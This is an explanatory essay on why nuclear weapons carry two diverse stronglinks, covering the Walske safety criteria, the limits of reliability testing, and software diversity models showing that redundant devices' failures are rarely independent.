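# Independence of paired nuclear weapon safety devices, and shared failures in diverse software and AI models

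## Why a weapon has two stronglinks

A stronglink is a rugged mechanical safety device inside a nuclear weapon that blocks the energy needed for detonation until it receives the right signal. US weapons typically have two, one after the other on the same path, and engineers build them differently so that whatever defeats one should leave the other working. If their failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance of the other failing, the probability that both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities, so two modest probabilities give a very small one.

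Software engineers have made the same argument for programs that separate teams write to do the same job, and machine-learning researchers have made it for groups of trained models that vote on an answer. Researchers can easily run programs and models many thousands of times and count how often supposedly independent ones fail together, but nobody can repeat a plane crash involving nuclear weapons that many times.

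Sandia National Laboratories engineers the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons. A weapon "must always work when needed, but never work otherwise", according to Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*. These two requirements conflict because every added safety device is another part that could fail and make the weapon a dud. Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the Army resisted an additional safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason.

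Crews met the "never" half of the requirement in early weapons by keeping the nuclear material in a removable capsule, apart from the rest of the bomb, until shortly before use. From the late 1950s, designers sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon during manufacture, which made weapons quicker to use and easier to maintain. Weapons then relied on switches instead of physical separation to prevent an unintended nuclear explosion. Many of those switches ran on small motors that needed only 28 volts from the aircraft. Weaver points out that a loose or shorted wire in a crash could supply the same voltage as a crew member arming the bomb.

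Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, lists fire, crushing and shock alongside electricity as hazards in an accident, and argues that engineers should assume they occur together, or one after another in the worst possible order. According to Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, earlier analysts had assumed that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short to ground would disable the weapon. These assumptions had no technical basis, and some of them were badly wrong. A short to ground could just as well spread further damage. Safety therefore had to come from parts designed to behave predictably in an accident.

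### The Walske criteria

In the mid-1960s, a typical safety requirement capped the probability of a nuclear weapon detonating prematurely during storage, transport and handling at one in a million. It was unclear whether this limit applied per weapon, per year or to the whole stockpile. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how this ambiguity came to bother Carl Walske, the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, through which the Defense Department dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission. If the limit applied per weapon, then with 10,000 weapons in the stockpile, the national risk came to about one in a hundred, a level no official would defend in public.

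Sandia's engineers told Walske that they had meant a limit of one in a million per accident involving one weapon. Everyday storage and handling then needed a separate, much lower limit, since every weapon goes through it. The limit agreed in the discussions was one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. For a stockpile of 10,000 weapons, that gives a total of one in 100,000, which Stevens describes as probably acceptable.

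Walske issued the result on March 14, 1968. The Walske criteria limit the probability of a premature nuclear detonation caused by malfunctioning components, when the weapon has received no input except specified signals such as those for monitoring and control:

- In normal environments, the probability must not exceed 1 in 10⁹ (one in a billion) per weapon lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, it must not exceed 1 in 10⁶ (one in a million) per exposure or accident.

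Both limits apply to a missile warhead before launch and to a bomb before the prearm signal. Looser limits apply afterwards. Stevens gives a limit of one in 10,000 for a warhead between launch and the final arming signal.

"Normal" conditions are the storage, transport and operating conditions that a weapon must come through in full working order. "Abnormal" conditions are those, such as a fuel fire or a crash, in which nobody expects the weapon to stay reliable but it must stay safe. A detonation means a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT, as restated in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012). These two numbers do not cover an accident that scatters plutonium without such a yield, though that would also be serious.

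The one-in-a-million limit applies once an accident has happened. Some agencies had previously included the chance of the accident itself, so a weapon could look safer simply because planes seldom crashed. Walske's wording ruled this out. His covering letter also expressed the understanding that the new standards would not add to development time or cost, but Weaver reports that by 1990 only half the stockpile had the safety design that Sandia developed in response.

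The same two numerical limits were still in a 2009 Department of Energy order, which Donnell quotes. The current version of that order, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), took effect this August and still lists preventing unintended detonation among its purposes. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Design Safety*, all US warheads meet the safety criteria in both kinds of environment, although some types lack some of the available safety features.

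### One path through the weapon

Sandia's design starts with a barrier around the parts critical to detonation. The barrier keeps any energy able to cause a detonation out of the space inside it, which is called the exclusion region. Plummer and Greenwood observe that a perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but also useless, because some energy has to get in when the president orders the weapon's use. The stronglink is a gate that forms part of the barrier when closed and lets energy through when open.

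A stronglink opens when it receives a unique signal, a pattern made up of two kinds of event and often 24 events long. Twenty-four events allow about 16.8 million patterns. Because accidents do not produce patterns at random, engineers also analyze each one to make sure that it does not resemble anything a damaged electrical system might produce. Plummer and Greenwood put the odds of a natural source generating the pattern at far less than one in a million. Most stronglinks also allow only one try, because a wrong event locks the mechanism and further signals neither advance nor reset it. The weapon does not store the pattern, which comes from outside when a crew deliberately arms the weapon.

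Any gate can fail, because a long enough fire will weaken any metal. The weapon therefore also has a weaklink, a part that it needs in order to detonate and that engineers design to fail permanently before the stronglinks do. A common choice is the capacitor that stores the firing energy, built from materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares the weaklink to the small red tube in a sprinkler head, which has to give way in a fire long before the steel around it does.

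Wolfgang follows the energy through an invented warhead that represents no actual US design. Signals from the missile first reach an internal on/off safety switch, then a stronglink drawn as a combination lock, a second stronglink drawn as a padlock, and finally a weaklink drawn as an ice-cream bar. The weaklink must be intact for the weapon to fire. The W76-1 submarine warhead has a similar arrangement, with an accelerometer that responds to launch and two stronglinks, one electrical and one magnetic.

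In a transport accident, a live power line falls on Wolfgang's warhead. The analysis assumes that the accident has damaged the internal safety switch and that current gets past it. The current then reaches the combination-lock stronglink, which stays shut because it has received no unique signal. If that stronglink fails, the current is still blocked by the padlock stronglink, which in a typical weapon requires a different pattern to open. The ice-cream bar is still intact, so only the two locks block the current, and both would have to fail for it to get through.

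After enough heating in a fuel fire, engineers can no longer be sure that either stronglink will work. If the design is right, the weaklink will have failed well before then, and the weapon cannot work whatever the stronglinks do. Engineers call this the thermal race, and the weaklink must fail first in every weapon.

### Splitting the requirement

For accidents, the arithmetic is short. Give each stronglink a chance of no more than one in a thousand of failing to do its job. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is at most

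1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

which is Walske's limit for abnormal environments. In normal environments the internal safety switch is undamaged and earns credit for another factor of a thousand, which brings the total to one in a billion. Engineers leave that third factor out of the accident calculation because they cannot count on the switch surviving. Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, sets out this same allocation: one safety subsystem for normal environments and two for abnormal ones, each held to less than one in a thousand. Donnell describes three subsystems as the minimum.

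The claimed chance of a stronglink failing is one in a thousand, although the odds of a stray signal causing a failure are far less than one in a million. The larger figure also has to cover damage to the hardware, which is much harder to bound.

The arithmetic fits a fire less neatly, because once the locks have softened, Wolfgang credits the weaklink with the whole one in a million. That figure then depends heavily on one kind of part. Plummer and Greenwood would prefer each stronglink to have its own independent weaklink, so that the one in a million is split in a fire too, but they concede that designers do not always manage this because space is short and acceptable weaklinks are hard to find.

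Wolfgang gives two reasons for not relying on a single device with a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Such a device would be much harder and more expensive to build, and its performance would be "almost impossible to verify". Showing that it met the requirement would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons would ever use.

### What testing can show

The size of that burden follows from a standard calculation. Suppose a device fails in any one trial with probability *p*, and the trials do not affect one another. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below *p*, a tester needs enough clean trials that a device as bad as *p* would manage such a run no more than 5% of the time:

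(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small *p*, *n* is about 3/*p*. At 50% confidence, a device right at the limit would pass the test half the time, and *n* falls to about 0.7/*p*.

| Failure probability to be shown | Clean trials for 50% confidence | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 700 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 700,000 | about 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 700 million | about 3 billion |

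Wolfgang's "hundreds of thousands" therefore matches the lenient column. At 95% confidence the number is several times higher. A single failure along the way would raise any of these numbers.

Splitting the requirement between two devices makes the testing look almost manageable, with 3,000 trials for each device instead of 3 million for one device that does the whole job. This reduction is valid only if the two failure probabilities can be multiplied, because the 6,000 trials test each device alone and don't measure how often both fail in the same accident. Testing the pair together to one in a million would still take 3 million trials, which nobody runs, so the one-in-a-million figure depends on assuming that the devices fail independently.

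Even 3,000 trials is a lot, because a realistic trial means burning, crushing or electrifying a stronglink, which often destroys it. Production of stronglinks for the W76-1 had been running for some years when Sandia Lab News reported the 1,000th. If engineers had destroyed all 1,000 in tests without one failure, they could have claimed, at 95% confidence, a failure probability below about one in 330.

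The accident record sets only a loose limit on the probability of a nuclear detonation. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which produced even a partial nuclear detonation. If all 32 are treated as clean trials, the record supports a probability of detonation below about one in eleven per accident. Even that limit is optimistic, because several of the early accidents involved bombs with no nuclear capsule in place.

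The number of tests is a smaller problem than the formula's assumption that every trial is a fair sample of the conditions the device will face. Nobody has a list of all possible accidents to sample from. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, writes that about 700 failure-free tests would give 50% confidence in a failure probability of no more than one in a thousand, but only for one particular subset of conditions. A different kind of fire, or a fire after a crushing impact, would require another 700 tests. Donnell argues that the tests are prohibitively expensive, that the facilities for some of them do not exist, and that no number of destructive tests would be enough given the uncertainty about accidents.

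So the one-in-a-thousand figure for a single stronglink already rests partly on engineering argument. Brewer acknowledges this in the 2018 slides, describing nuclear safety as "asserted" on the basis of design from basic physics and chemistry, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. Some of that argument is strong. A material's melting point does not depend on how the accident began, and engineers have kept stronglinks mechanical because mechanical parts behave predictably when damaged. But engineering argument is a different kind of support from 3,000 trials without a failure, and the criteria's precise-looking numbers do not show the difference.

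### Redundancy, diversity and shared causes

Putting two stronglinks on one path is redundancy, which means having more than one device do the same job. Redundancy alone does not justify multiplying their failure probabilities, because two identical stronglinks would share every design flaw, and an accident harsh enough to make one fail through such a flaw would make the other fail too. Diversity means making the redundant devices different. Plummer and Greenwood explain that designers use two different types of stronglink mechanism to gain independence and to prevent "common mode failures".

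Brewer's 2014 slides distinguish common-cause failures from common-mode failures. In a common-cause failure, several parts of a system fail because of the same event or type of event, whether or not they fail in the same way. A common-mode failure is a common-cause failure in which the parts also fail in a similar way.

Brewer gives an example of each. In one, a maintenance worker follows a faulty procedure and leaves three identical valves open when they should be closed. This is a common-mode failure because one cause made all three valves fail in the same way. In the other, lightning strikes a system. One part suffers a minor electrical short, another deflagrates (burns very rapidly), another melts, and a fourth, which contains a solenoid, moves to an unsafe position. This is a common-cause failure but not a common-mode one, because a single strike made the four parts fail in different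 ways.

Brewer says the distinction is unnecessary for many purposes. It matters a good deal, however, for a pair of stronglinks. The parts in the lightning example differed from one another, but that did not protect them. Similarly, using three different makes of valve would not have helped if the same faulty procedure covered all three. Diversity protects against a cause of failure only when the difference between the devices lets one of them withstand it. Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, therefore warns that multiplying the two figures "requires great confidence in the degree of independence achieved".

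## What multiplying two failure probabilities requires

Call the two stronglinks A and B, and let P(A) be the probability that A fails in an accident. The probability that both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where P(B given A) is the probability that B fails in those accidents in which A has failed. This holds for any two events. The one-in-a-million calculation uses plain P(B) in place of P(B given A), which gives the right answer only if the two are equal. When they are equal, the failures are statistically independent.

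The claim therefore concerns B's behavior in an unusual set of accidents, the one in a thousand in which A has already failed. How well B does in the other 999 is beside the point. If each device fails in one accident in a thousand, the possibilities look like this:

| Share of A's failures in which B fails too | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1 million | the same |
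| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times higher |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times higher |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times higher |

B's own failure probability is one in a thousand in every row, so testing B alone could not show which row applies. If B fails in 10% of the accidents that defeat A, the pair misses the requirement by a factor of 100, even though B still works in the other 90%.

Brewer notes in the 2009 slides that textbook examples of independence, such as coin flips, dice and well-shuffled cards, have fixed rules, while accidents do not. Keeping one stronglink from affecting the other is easier than dealing with common causes, because a common cause can be as simple as one accident being worse than another.

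### Dependence without contact

Suppose 1% of accidents are severe. In a severe accident, devices A and B each fail with probability 0.1, independently of each other. In all other accidents, neither device fails.

Out of a million accidents, 10,000 are severe. Devices A and B each fail in 1,000 of those and in none of the others, so each has a failure rate of one in a thousand. But B fails in a tenth of the accidents in which A fails, so both fail in 100 accidents, a rate of one in ten thousand. Multiplying the two devices' failure rates would have predicted only one such accident in the million.

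A's failure is evidence about how severe the accident is. Before anyone knows whether A failed, the chance that the accident is severe is 1%. Once A has failed, the accident must be severe, so B's chance of failing rises from 0.001 to 0.1. This is true even if neither device affects the other, and even if they came from different factories and work on different physical principles.

The two failures are independent within severe accidents and, trivially, within mild ones. This is conditional independence, meaning independence once the kind of accident is known. Multiplying the two overall failure probabilities requires independence across all accidents taken together, which conditional independence does not guarantee.

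The size of the error depends on how concentrated the failures are. Two devices could each fail once in a thousand accidents overall, and only in severe ones. If severe accidents made up 10% of the total and each device failed independently in one in a hundred of them, both would fail once in 100,000 accidents. If severe accidents made up only 0.1% and always defeated both devices, both would fail once in a thousand. Designing a device to withstand every ordinary accident makes it safer but leaves only extreme accidents to defeat it, so the product of the two probabilities becomes a worse estimate of how often both devices fail.

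### The varying-difficulty rule

The general rule for multiplying failure probabilities comes from software. In the early 1980s, engineers hoped to make flight-control programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. They borrowed their reliability calculations from hardware, including the assumption that failures are independent. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked what conditions that assumption requires.

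They treated writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that a population of programmers might produce. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that get x wrong. Eckhardt and Lee called this the intensity of coincident errors, and later authors call it difficulty. The derivation is short:

1. On a particular input x, a randomly drawn program fails with probability θ(x). Two programs drawn separately both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)².
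2. Inputs also arrive at random. Averaged over them, one program fails with a probability equal to the mean of θ, and two programs both fail with a probability equal to the mean of θ².
3. For any quantity that varies, the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance.

So

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If failures were independent, the probability that both members of a pair fail would be the squared mean. A variance cannot be negative, so the average probability that both fail is never lower than this. It equals the squared mean only if every input that can arise is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

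In the accident example, difficulty is 0.1 in 1% of accidents and zero in the rest. The mean difficulty is 0.001, and its square is 0.000001. The mean of the squares, which is the probability of a double failure, is 0.01 × 0.1², or 0.0001. The difference, 0.000099, is the variance in difficulty, and it accounts for 99% of the double failures.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the same rule in a form that shows what one failure implies about the other:

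P(B given A) = mean difficulty + variance ÷ mean difficulty

For the accidents, that is 0.001 + 0.099, or 0.1, the figure found by counting.

Eckhardt and Lee warn against assuming that dependence matters less when failures are rare. They imagine two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, with the two conditions equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, and both land tails with probability 0.26, where independence would give 0.25. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the tails probability across the two conditions. That is about a hundred times the variance in the accident example, but only 4% of the independent prediction, so hardly anyone would notice it. When the independent prediction is one in a million, even a much smaller variance can far exceed it.

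Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they made up a distribution they considered reasonable. In it, nearly 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. An average program then fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. The probability that two programs fail together is about 6 in a million, roughly 150 times what independence predicts. When versions vote on the output, five would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion if they failed independently, but under this distribution it takes seventeen.

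Voting can make failure more likely. If more than half of the population of versions gets an input wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority on that input more likely. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, seven versions did better than any larger number.

The result is built on an imaginary population of programmers, but its main assumption favors independence. Drawing programs separately amounts to perfect isolation between teams, so what one team produces doesn't affect the chance that the other's program fails on a given input. Littlewood and colleagues remark that advocates of diversity might regard this isolation as an unattainable ideal, yet even then the failures are dependent. They also stress that the difficulty of an input depends on both the task and how the teams develop software, so a change in method may make different inputs the hard ones.

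However, the rule describes an average over many possible pairs, and a particular pair can be better or worse. Two programs might never fail on the same input, for example. For a known pair, Littlewood and colleagues replace the variance with the covariance of the two programs' failures, which measures how far those failures fall on the same inputs. Someone assessing a weapon has only one pair of stronglink designs to judge, so the rule gives them good reason to expect dependence, but they can't use it to calculate how much.

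The same mathematics applies to hardware, with accidents in place of inputs. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood (1996) extends an older model of redundant hardware in which a component's failure probability changes with its operating environment. If that probability changes, a system of similar components is less reliable than it would be if the components failed independently.

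### When A and B find different accidents hard

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from one population, so whatever was hard for one was equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that restriction. If two teams use different methods, each method has its own difficulty function, θA and θB, and the rule becomes

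P(both fail) = mean of θA × mean of θB + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, illustrates the negative case with graphs of the two functions in which the spikes of one line up with the dips of the other. If both teams use the same method, the covariance equals the variance, which gives Eckhardt and Lee's rule.

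This is the mathematical case for building two stronglinks differently, and a variation on the accident example shows how much it can achieve. Suppose that 1% of accidents involve a severe fire and 1% involve severe crushing. A fails in a tenth of the severe fires and B in a tenth of the severe crushings, and neither fails otherwise. Each still fails once in a thousand accidents. How often both fail now depends on how often the two hazards come together:

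| How often a severe fire also involves severe crushing | Probability that both devices fail |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of the time, as chance alone would give | 1 in 1 million |
| Half the time | 1 in 20,000 |
| Always | 1 in 10,000 |

Diversity works well in the top two rows. In the third, it only halves the number of double failures compared with the bottom row, where it has no effect. The probability of a double failure stays within a factor of two of one in a million only if severe crushing accompanies no more than 2% of severe fires. A plane crash can easily cause both, and Donnell advised assuming that hazards arrive together or in the worst order. Different weaknesses help, but an engineer who relies on them also needs to know how the hazards are related.

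Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, studied a nuclear reactor protection system with two channels, each sufficient on its own. They note, crediting Littlewood and Miller, that if one channel's failure probability is the same for every kind of demand, the covariance is zero no matter how much the other channel's probability varies. The same would hold for a pair of stronglinks if one were equally likely to fail in every accident, because the other's failure would then carry no information about it. A constant failure probability is hard to imagine for a device whose main threat is physical damage, though it might describe one whose rare failures came entirely from random manufacturing flaws.

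Negative covariance would be better still. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a pair of faults in reactor-protection programs in which one program, when wrong, always output a 1 and the other always output a 0. Since only one of those answers could be wrong at a time, the two programs could never fail together. Brewer warns readers not to confuse mutually exclusive failures like these with independent ones. They are strongly dependent, and here the dependence is beneficial.

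If an assessor could show that the covariance was negative, the simple product would be a safe overestimate of the pair's failure probability. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this in a real application. They take the more modest view that two methods will always differ somewhat, so a diverse pair should do better than Eckhardt and Lee's rule implies, provided that each version is as reliable as before. But if the only alternative to method A is much less reliable, a pair made with both methods can fail more often than a pair made with A alone, even though its two versions tend to fail on different cases.

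### A limit on each accident

All of these probabilities are averages over accidents. Walske's limit of one in a million applies "per exposure or accident", which could mean the average over the accidents that happen or the maximum for any single accident, including the worst.

If the limit is read as a ceiling, it rules out the devices in the first example. In a severe accident, each fails with probability 0.1, so both fail with probability 0.01, which is 10,000 times the limit. The other 99% of accidents are harmless, but that doesn't offset the excess.

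Multiplication also gives a valid limit if each subsystem's failure probability has a ceiling that holds in every accident. Brewer asks for an independent response from both subsystems at the one-in-a-thousand level in *all* abnormal environments. Suppose that A and B each fail with probability at most 0.001 in every possible accident, and that their failures are independent given the accident. Then the probability of a double failure is at most one in a million in every accident, so the average across accidents is also at most one in a million, however much they vary in difficulty.

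Bishop and colleagues make the equivalent point about the reactor, that using a failure probability the software does not exceed for any class of demand gives a conservative, possibly very conservative, figure for the system. In the accident example, devices that failed at the one-in-a-thousand limit in severe accidents and never failed in mild ones would both fail only once in 100 million accidents on average.

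The per-accident reading therefore makes the argument sounder, but it requires far more of each device. A device that often fails in a few accidents might still have a failure probability of one in a thousand across all of them. Claiming that probability for the worst accident is much stronger, and no physical object could meet it in an accident of unlimited violence. Brewer adds that the emphasis is usually on "credible" abnormal environments. The calculation therefore depends on which accidents engineers count as credible, because the ones they exclude include those most likely to defeat both devices. Fire is a partial exception, because the weaklink should already have failed by the time the stronglinks become unreliable.

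A single kind of accident, such as a "fuel fire", can also include fires of very different heat and duration. If engineers establish only that each device fails in one in a thousand fuel fires on average, the original problem returns, with severe fires in place of severe accidents. Bishop and colleagues warn that their own results become too optimistic if failure probabilities vary within a class of demands. They propose using a failure probability at least as high as the worst case within the class. For fuel fires, this means showing that each device meets its limit in the most demanding fire in the class, not just in the average one.

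Even a complete description of the accident would not guarantee conditional independence, because it leaves out the devices' condition beforehand. Both might have the same assembly error or have spent years in the same storage. Darby (2011), in *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation*, raises this concern about ageing across groups of weapons. The limits then in use assumed that items fail independently, but ageing could degrade many of them in the same way. Ageing could likewise degrade two stronglinks that have spent decades inside one weapon.

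### Why testing cannot establish independence

Butler and Finelli (1991) argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers cannot test for independence when failure probabilities are very low. They had in mind systems such as aircraft controls, for which the tolerable probability of failure is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours.

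Their example has three program versions and a majority vote, so the system fails when at least two versions are wrong on the same input. Each version fails on one input in a million. There are three possible pairs, and under independence each pair fails together with probability 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, so the system fails with probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹², or 3 in a trillion, per input. At one input per second, that is about 1 in 100 million per hour.

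Without the assumption of independence, the same three programs could have a failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour. Measurements of the individual programs don't narrow that range, so the low figure comes almost entirely from the assumption.

Measuring how often the versions fail together is as hard as testing a single ultra-reliable program if two versions failing together is enough to bring down the system. In that case, the system's failure probability is at least as large as the probability that any given pair fails together. To show that the system meets a limit of one in a billion, testers would therefore have to show that every pair does, or find some other way to establish the system's figure directly. Butler and Finelli calculate that for a system with a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission, 10,000 copies running at once would take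 114 years on average to produce one failure.

A shorter test can mislead, because a result with no coincident failures looks like evidence of independence. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independence then predicts that a given pair will fail together once in 10 billion hours. Suppose the true rate of coincident failures is once in 10 million hours. In a century of testing, or about 876,000 hours, each version would fail about nine times, but there would be a 92% chance of seeing no coincident failure. The testers might then declare the versions independent and give the system a failure probability of 3 in 10 billion per hour, when the true figure is more than 300 times higher.

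Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments of this kind can refute independence but cannot establish it for programs good enough for a critical system. In programs that reliable, coincident failures are too rare to count. When programs fail often, testers can observe enough coincident failures in a reasonable time to compare them with the number expected under independence, as researchers did with student-written programs in the 1980s. But finding independence among unreliable programs would not establish it for reliable ones, which might behave differently.

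They also saw little hope in a better model that would calculate the rate of coincident failure from quantities testers can measure. Building one would require discovering how those quantities relate to coincident failures. Programming errors come from human reasoning, so no physical law describes that relationship, and experiments could reveal it only for programs that fail fairly often. Applying it to highly reliable programs would again be extrapolation.

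The stronglink figures are less extreme than those for aircraft software, and a long failure-free test of a single item is sometimes feasible. Littlewood and colleagues mention one completed on the protection software of Britain's Sizewell B reactor. Showing by test that a pair is reliable enough is harder. Suppose engineers could subject 3,000 complete pairs to a fair sample of accidents, and the true probability of a double failure was one in 10,000, as in the severe-accident example. They would have about a 74% chance of seeing no double failure, even though that probability was a hundred times the required limit.

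Measuring P(B given A) directly does not reduce the testing needed. To show with 95% confidence that B fails in no more than one in a thousand of the accidents in which A fails, engineers would need about 3,000 trials in which A failed and B held. A fails in only one in a thousand trials, so getting those 3,000 would take about 3 million trials, the same amount of testing that splitting the requirement was meant to avoid.

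Butler and Finelli make an exception for some hardware. If redundant computers sit in separate enclosures with their own power supplies, electrically isolated and well shielded, they consider it reasonable to assume that physical breakdowns are independent, though they add that nobody can prove it. They do not extend this assumption to design flaws in hardware or software. Stronglinks fit the exception poorly because two of them sit in the same weapon and have to withstand the same crash, while the computers mostly break down through wear and chance faults in surroundings that engineers control.

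## Choosing how the two devices should differ

Designers can choose how each stronglink responds to an accident, but not which accident occurs. In *A Unidirectional Rotary Solenoid as Applied to Stronglinks*, Kenderdine (1988) justifies the different designs and signals as protection against an unforeseen weakness in one device. That reasoning supports almost any difference between the two, but for known hazards, engineers can be more selective about which differences they use.

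### The parts of a stronglink

Plummer and Greenwood divide a stronglink into four elements:

- The driver, a solenoid or a motor, turns electrical pulses into motion.
- The pattern discriminator checks that motion against the unique signal and locks if an event is wrong.
- The energy control element is the gate itself.
- The status monitor reports whether the gate is open or closed.

Varying the driver does little against stray power, because an ordinary current can move any solenoid or motor. This is why the discriminator sits between the driver and the gate. Ready/safe switches, an earlier type of safety device, had no unique signal, and Donnell counts 25 that operated by accident between 1961 and 1981 through equipment malfunction or human error. The type of driver matters more in an impact. Kenderdine notes that rotary solenoids are easier to balance against sudden acceleration than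 linear ones, so using a linear solenoid in the second device just to make it different would give up that advantage.

Discriminators leave more room for useful differences. According to Kenderdine, stronglinks up to 1988 used one of two general types of discriminator. One type has gates that let rows of teeth pass only in the right order. In the other, a wrong event traps a ratchet wheel. Kenderdine's new design instead had two sets of gears that jam against each other. A wear problem peculiar to the ratchet would not affect the other two designs. But all three are small toothed metal mechanisms, so using different types in the two devices protects less against crushing than against a flaw in one design.

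The protection that the stronglinks' different patterns give depends on how the patterns reach the weapon. According to a Sandia report, *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission*, the chance of an accidental pattern depends on the other traffic on the communication channel, and dependence in that traffic can raise it. Two patterns sent down one channel are exposed to the same traffic. In the 2009 slides, Brewer similarly asked whether two people should each enter one 24-event pattern or one person should enter all 48 events. If two people enter them, one person's mistake can supply at most one of the patterns.

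Designers have the most options when choosing the gate. Plummer and Greenwood list electrical contacts, explosive pellets, ferrite buttons (small pieces of magnetic ceramic), and optical fibers or prisms. Kenderdine reports that Sandia had also considered gas valves and locks on the shaft of an alternator. The gate determines what kind of energy the stronglink must block, so two different gates can respond very differently to lightning or a live wire.

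The status monitor doesn't block anything, so using a different monitor in each device adds little protection in an accident. It would contribute to a shared failure mainly indirectly, for instance if one faulty circuit made both devices appear closed to a crew.

### Pairs that went into weapons

Sandia's first generation of stronglinks, from the early 1970s, paired the MC2935 trajectory stronglink with the MC2969 intent stronglink. They were designed to guard against stray power from damaged wiring. Each device is named for what its signal represents. The intent signal conveys a human decision to use the weapon, and the trajectory signal shows that the weapon is going through the flight expected in a real delivery.

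That difference addresses the problem that accidents often resemble deliveries. Plummer and Greenwood ask how a bomb could detect whether a crew had released it on purpose. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, one of its two bombs came down under an open parachute, much as it would have in a deliberate drop. A device that responds only to flight has difficulty distinguishing the two cases, but in an accident the intent stronglink still receives no signal. The trajectory stronglink protects against the opposite error, when a mistaken intent signal reaches a weapon still on the ground.

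In other respects the MC2935 and MC2969 were alike. Both used electrical contacts as gates, and the energy passing through them charged a capacitor that was also the only weaklink. The second set of contacts added little protection against a high voltage beyond what the first provided.

Designers developed the detonator stronglink for accidents that break the weapon apart. The detonator cables run from the firing set, which supplies the firing energy, through the barrier around the nuclear explosive package. If an accident separates the firing set from the package, a stronglink inside the firing set can no longer protect the explosives. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory therefore put a stronglink at the explosive end of the cables. The detonator can set off the main charge only through a small explosive pellet, which the stronglink holds out of line until the stronglink receives its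 signal.

Two types of weapon used this device in series with an electrical-contact stronglink in the firing set. The two stronglinks differed in the kind of energy they blocked, where they sat and how a severe impact would affect them. Their weaklinks also differed, because the pellet was itself designed to fail in a fire. This pair differs in more ways that matter in an accident than any other published pair, but both devices depended on electrical pulses to drive a mechanical lock.

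The MC3831 dual magnetic stronglink came from concern that high voltage can break down the gap between open electrical contacts. A magnetic stronglink splits a transformer in two and puts a shutter between the halves. Until the right signal moves ferrite between them, too little magnetic field gets through to carry substantial energy. Kenderdine notes that with this design no wires need to cross into the exclusion region, which removes a path for lightning.

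Both stronglinks in the MC3831 are magnetic. They sit together in the middle of the firing set, and a capacitor is again the weaklink. This pair has fewer differences than the one with the detonator stronglink, but both of its gates resist lightning. A pair with one magnetic gate and one set of contacts has only one gate that does. Designers can remove a known shared cause of failure by making both devices withstand it, even if the devices are identical. However, an unforeseen flaw in the magnetic shutters could affect both.

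The W76-1 warhead, in production from 2006, went back to pairing one electrical stronglink with one magnetic stronglink. If the ferrite turned out to have a defect, the electrical stronglink would be unaffected. The pair depends more on the magnetic stronglink for protection against very high voltage, unless designers have since made the electrical contacts more resistant. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether very high voltage is a greater danger than an undiscovered flaw, and nobody has the failure data to settle that.

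### Ten kinds of difference

Brewer's 2009 slides list ten kinds of difference that designers can use to make safety subsystems independent, without matching them to particular hazards. Matched up, they look roughly like this:

| Difference | Shared cause it can remove | Shared cause it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | A local blow or flame that reaches only one device | A fire or impact that involves the whole weapon |
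| Orientation | A shock along one direction | Heat, or a tumbling crash |
| Geometry | A force that bends or jams one shape | Heat that weakens a material both devices use |
| Materials | Corrosion or ageing that affects one material | A force greater than either material can bear |
| Chemical phase, such as solid or liquid | A process that affects only one phase | An impact that breaks both devices open |
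| Type of energy | Stray energy of one kind, such as lightning | Crushing that damages both mechanisms |
| Level of energy | A stray source too weak to operate one device | A source strong enough for both |
| Timing | A brief disturbance | Lasting damage |
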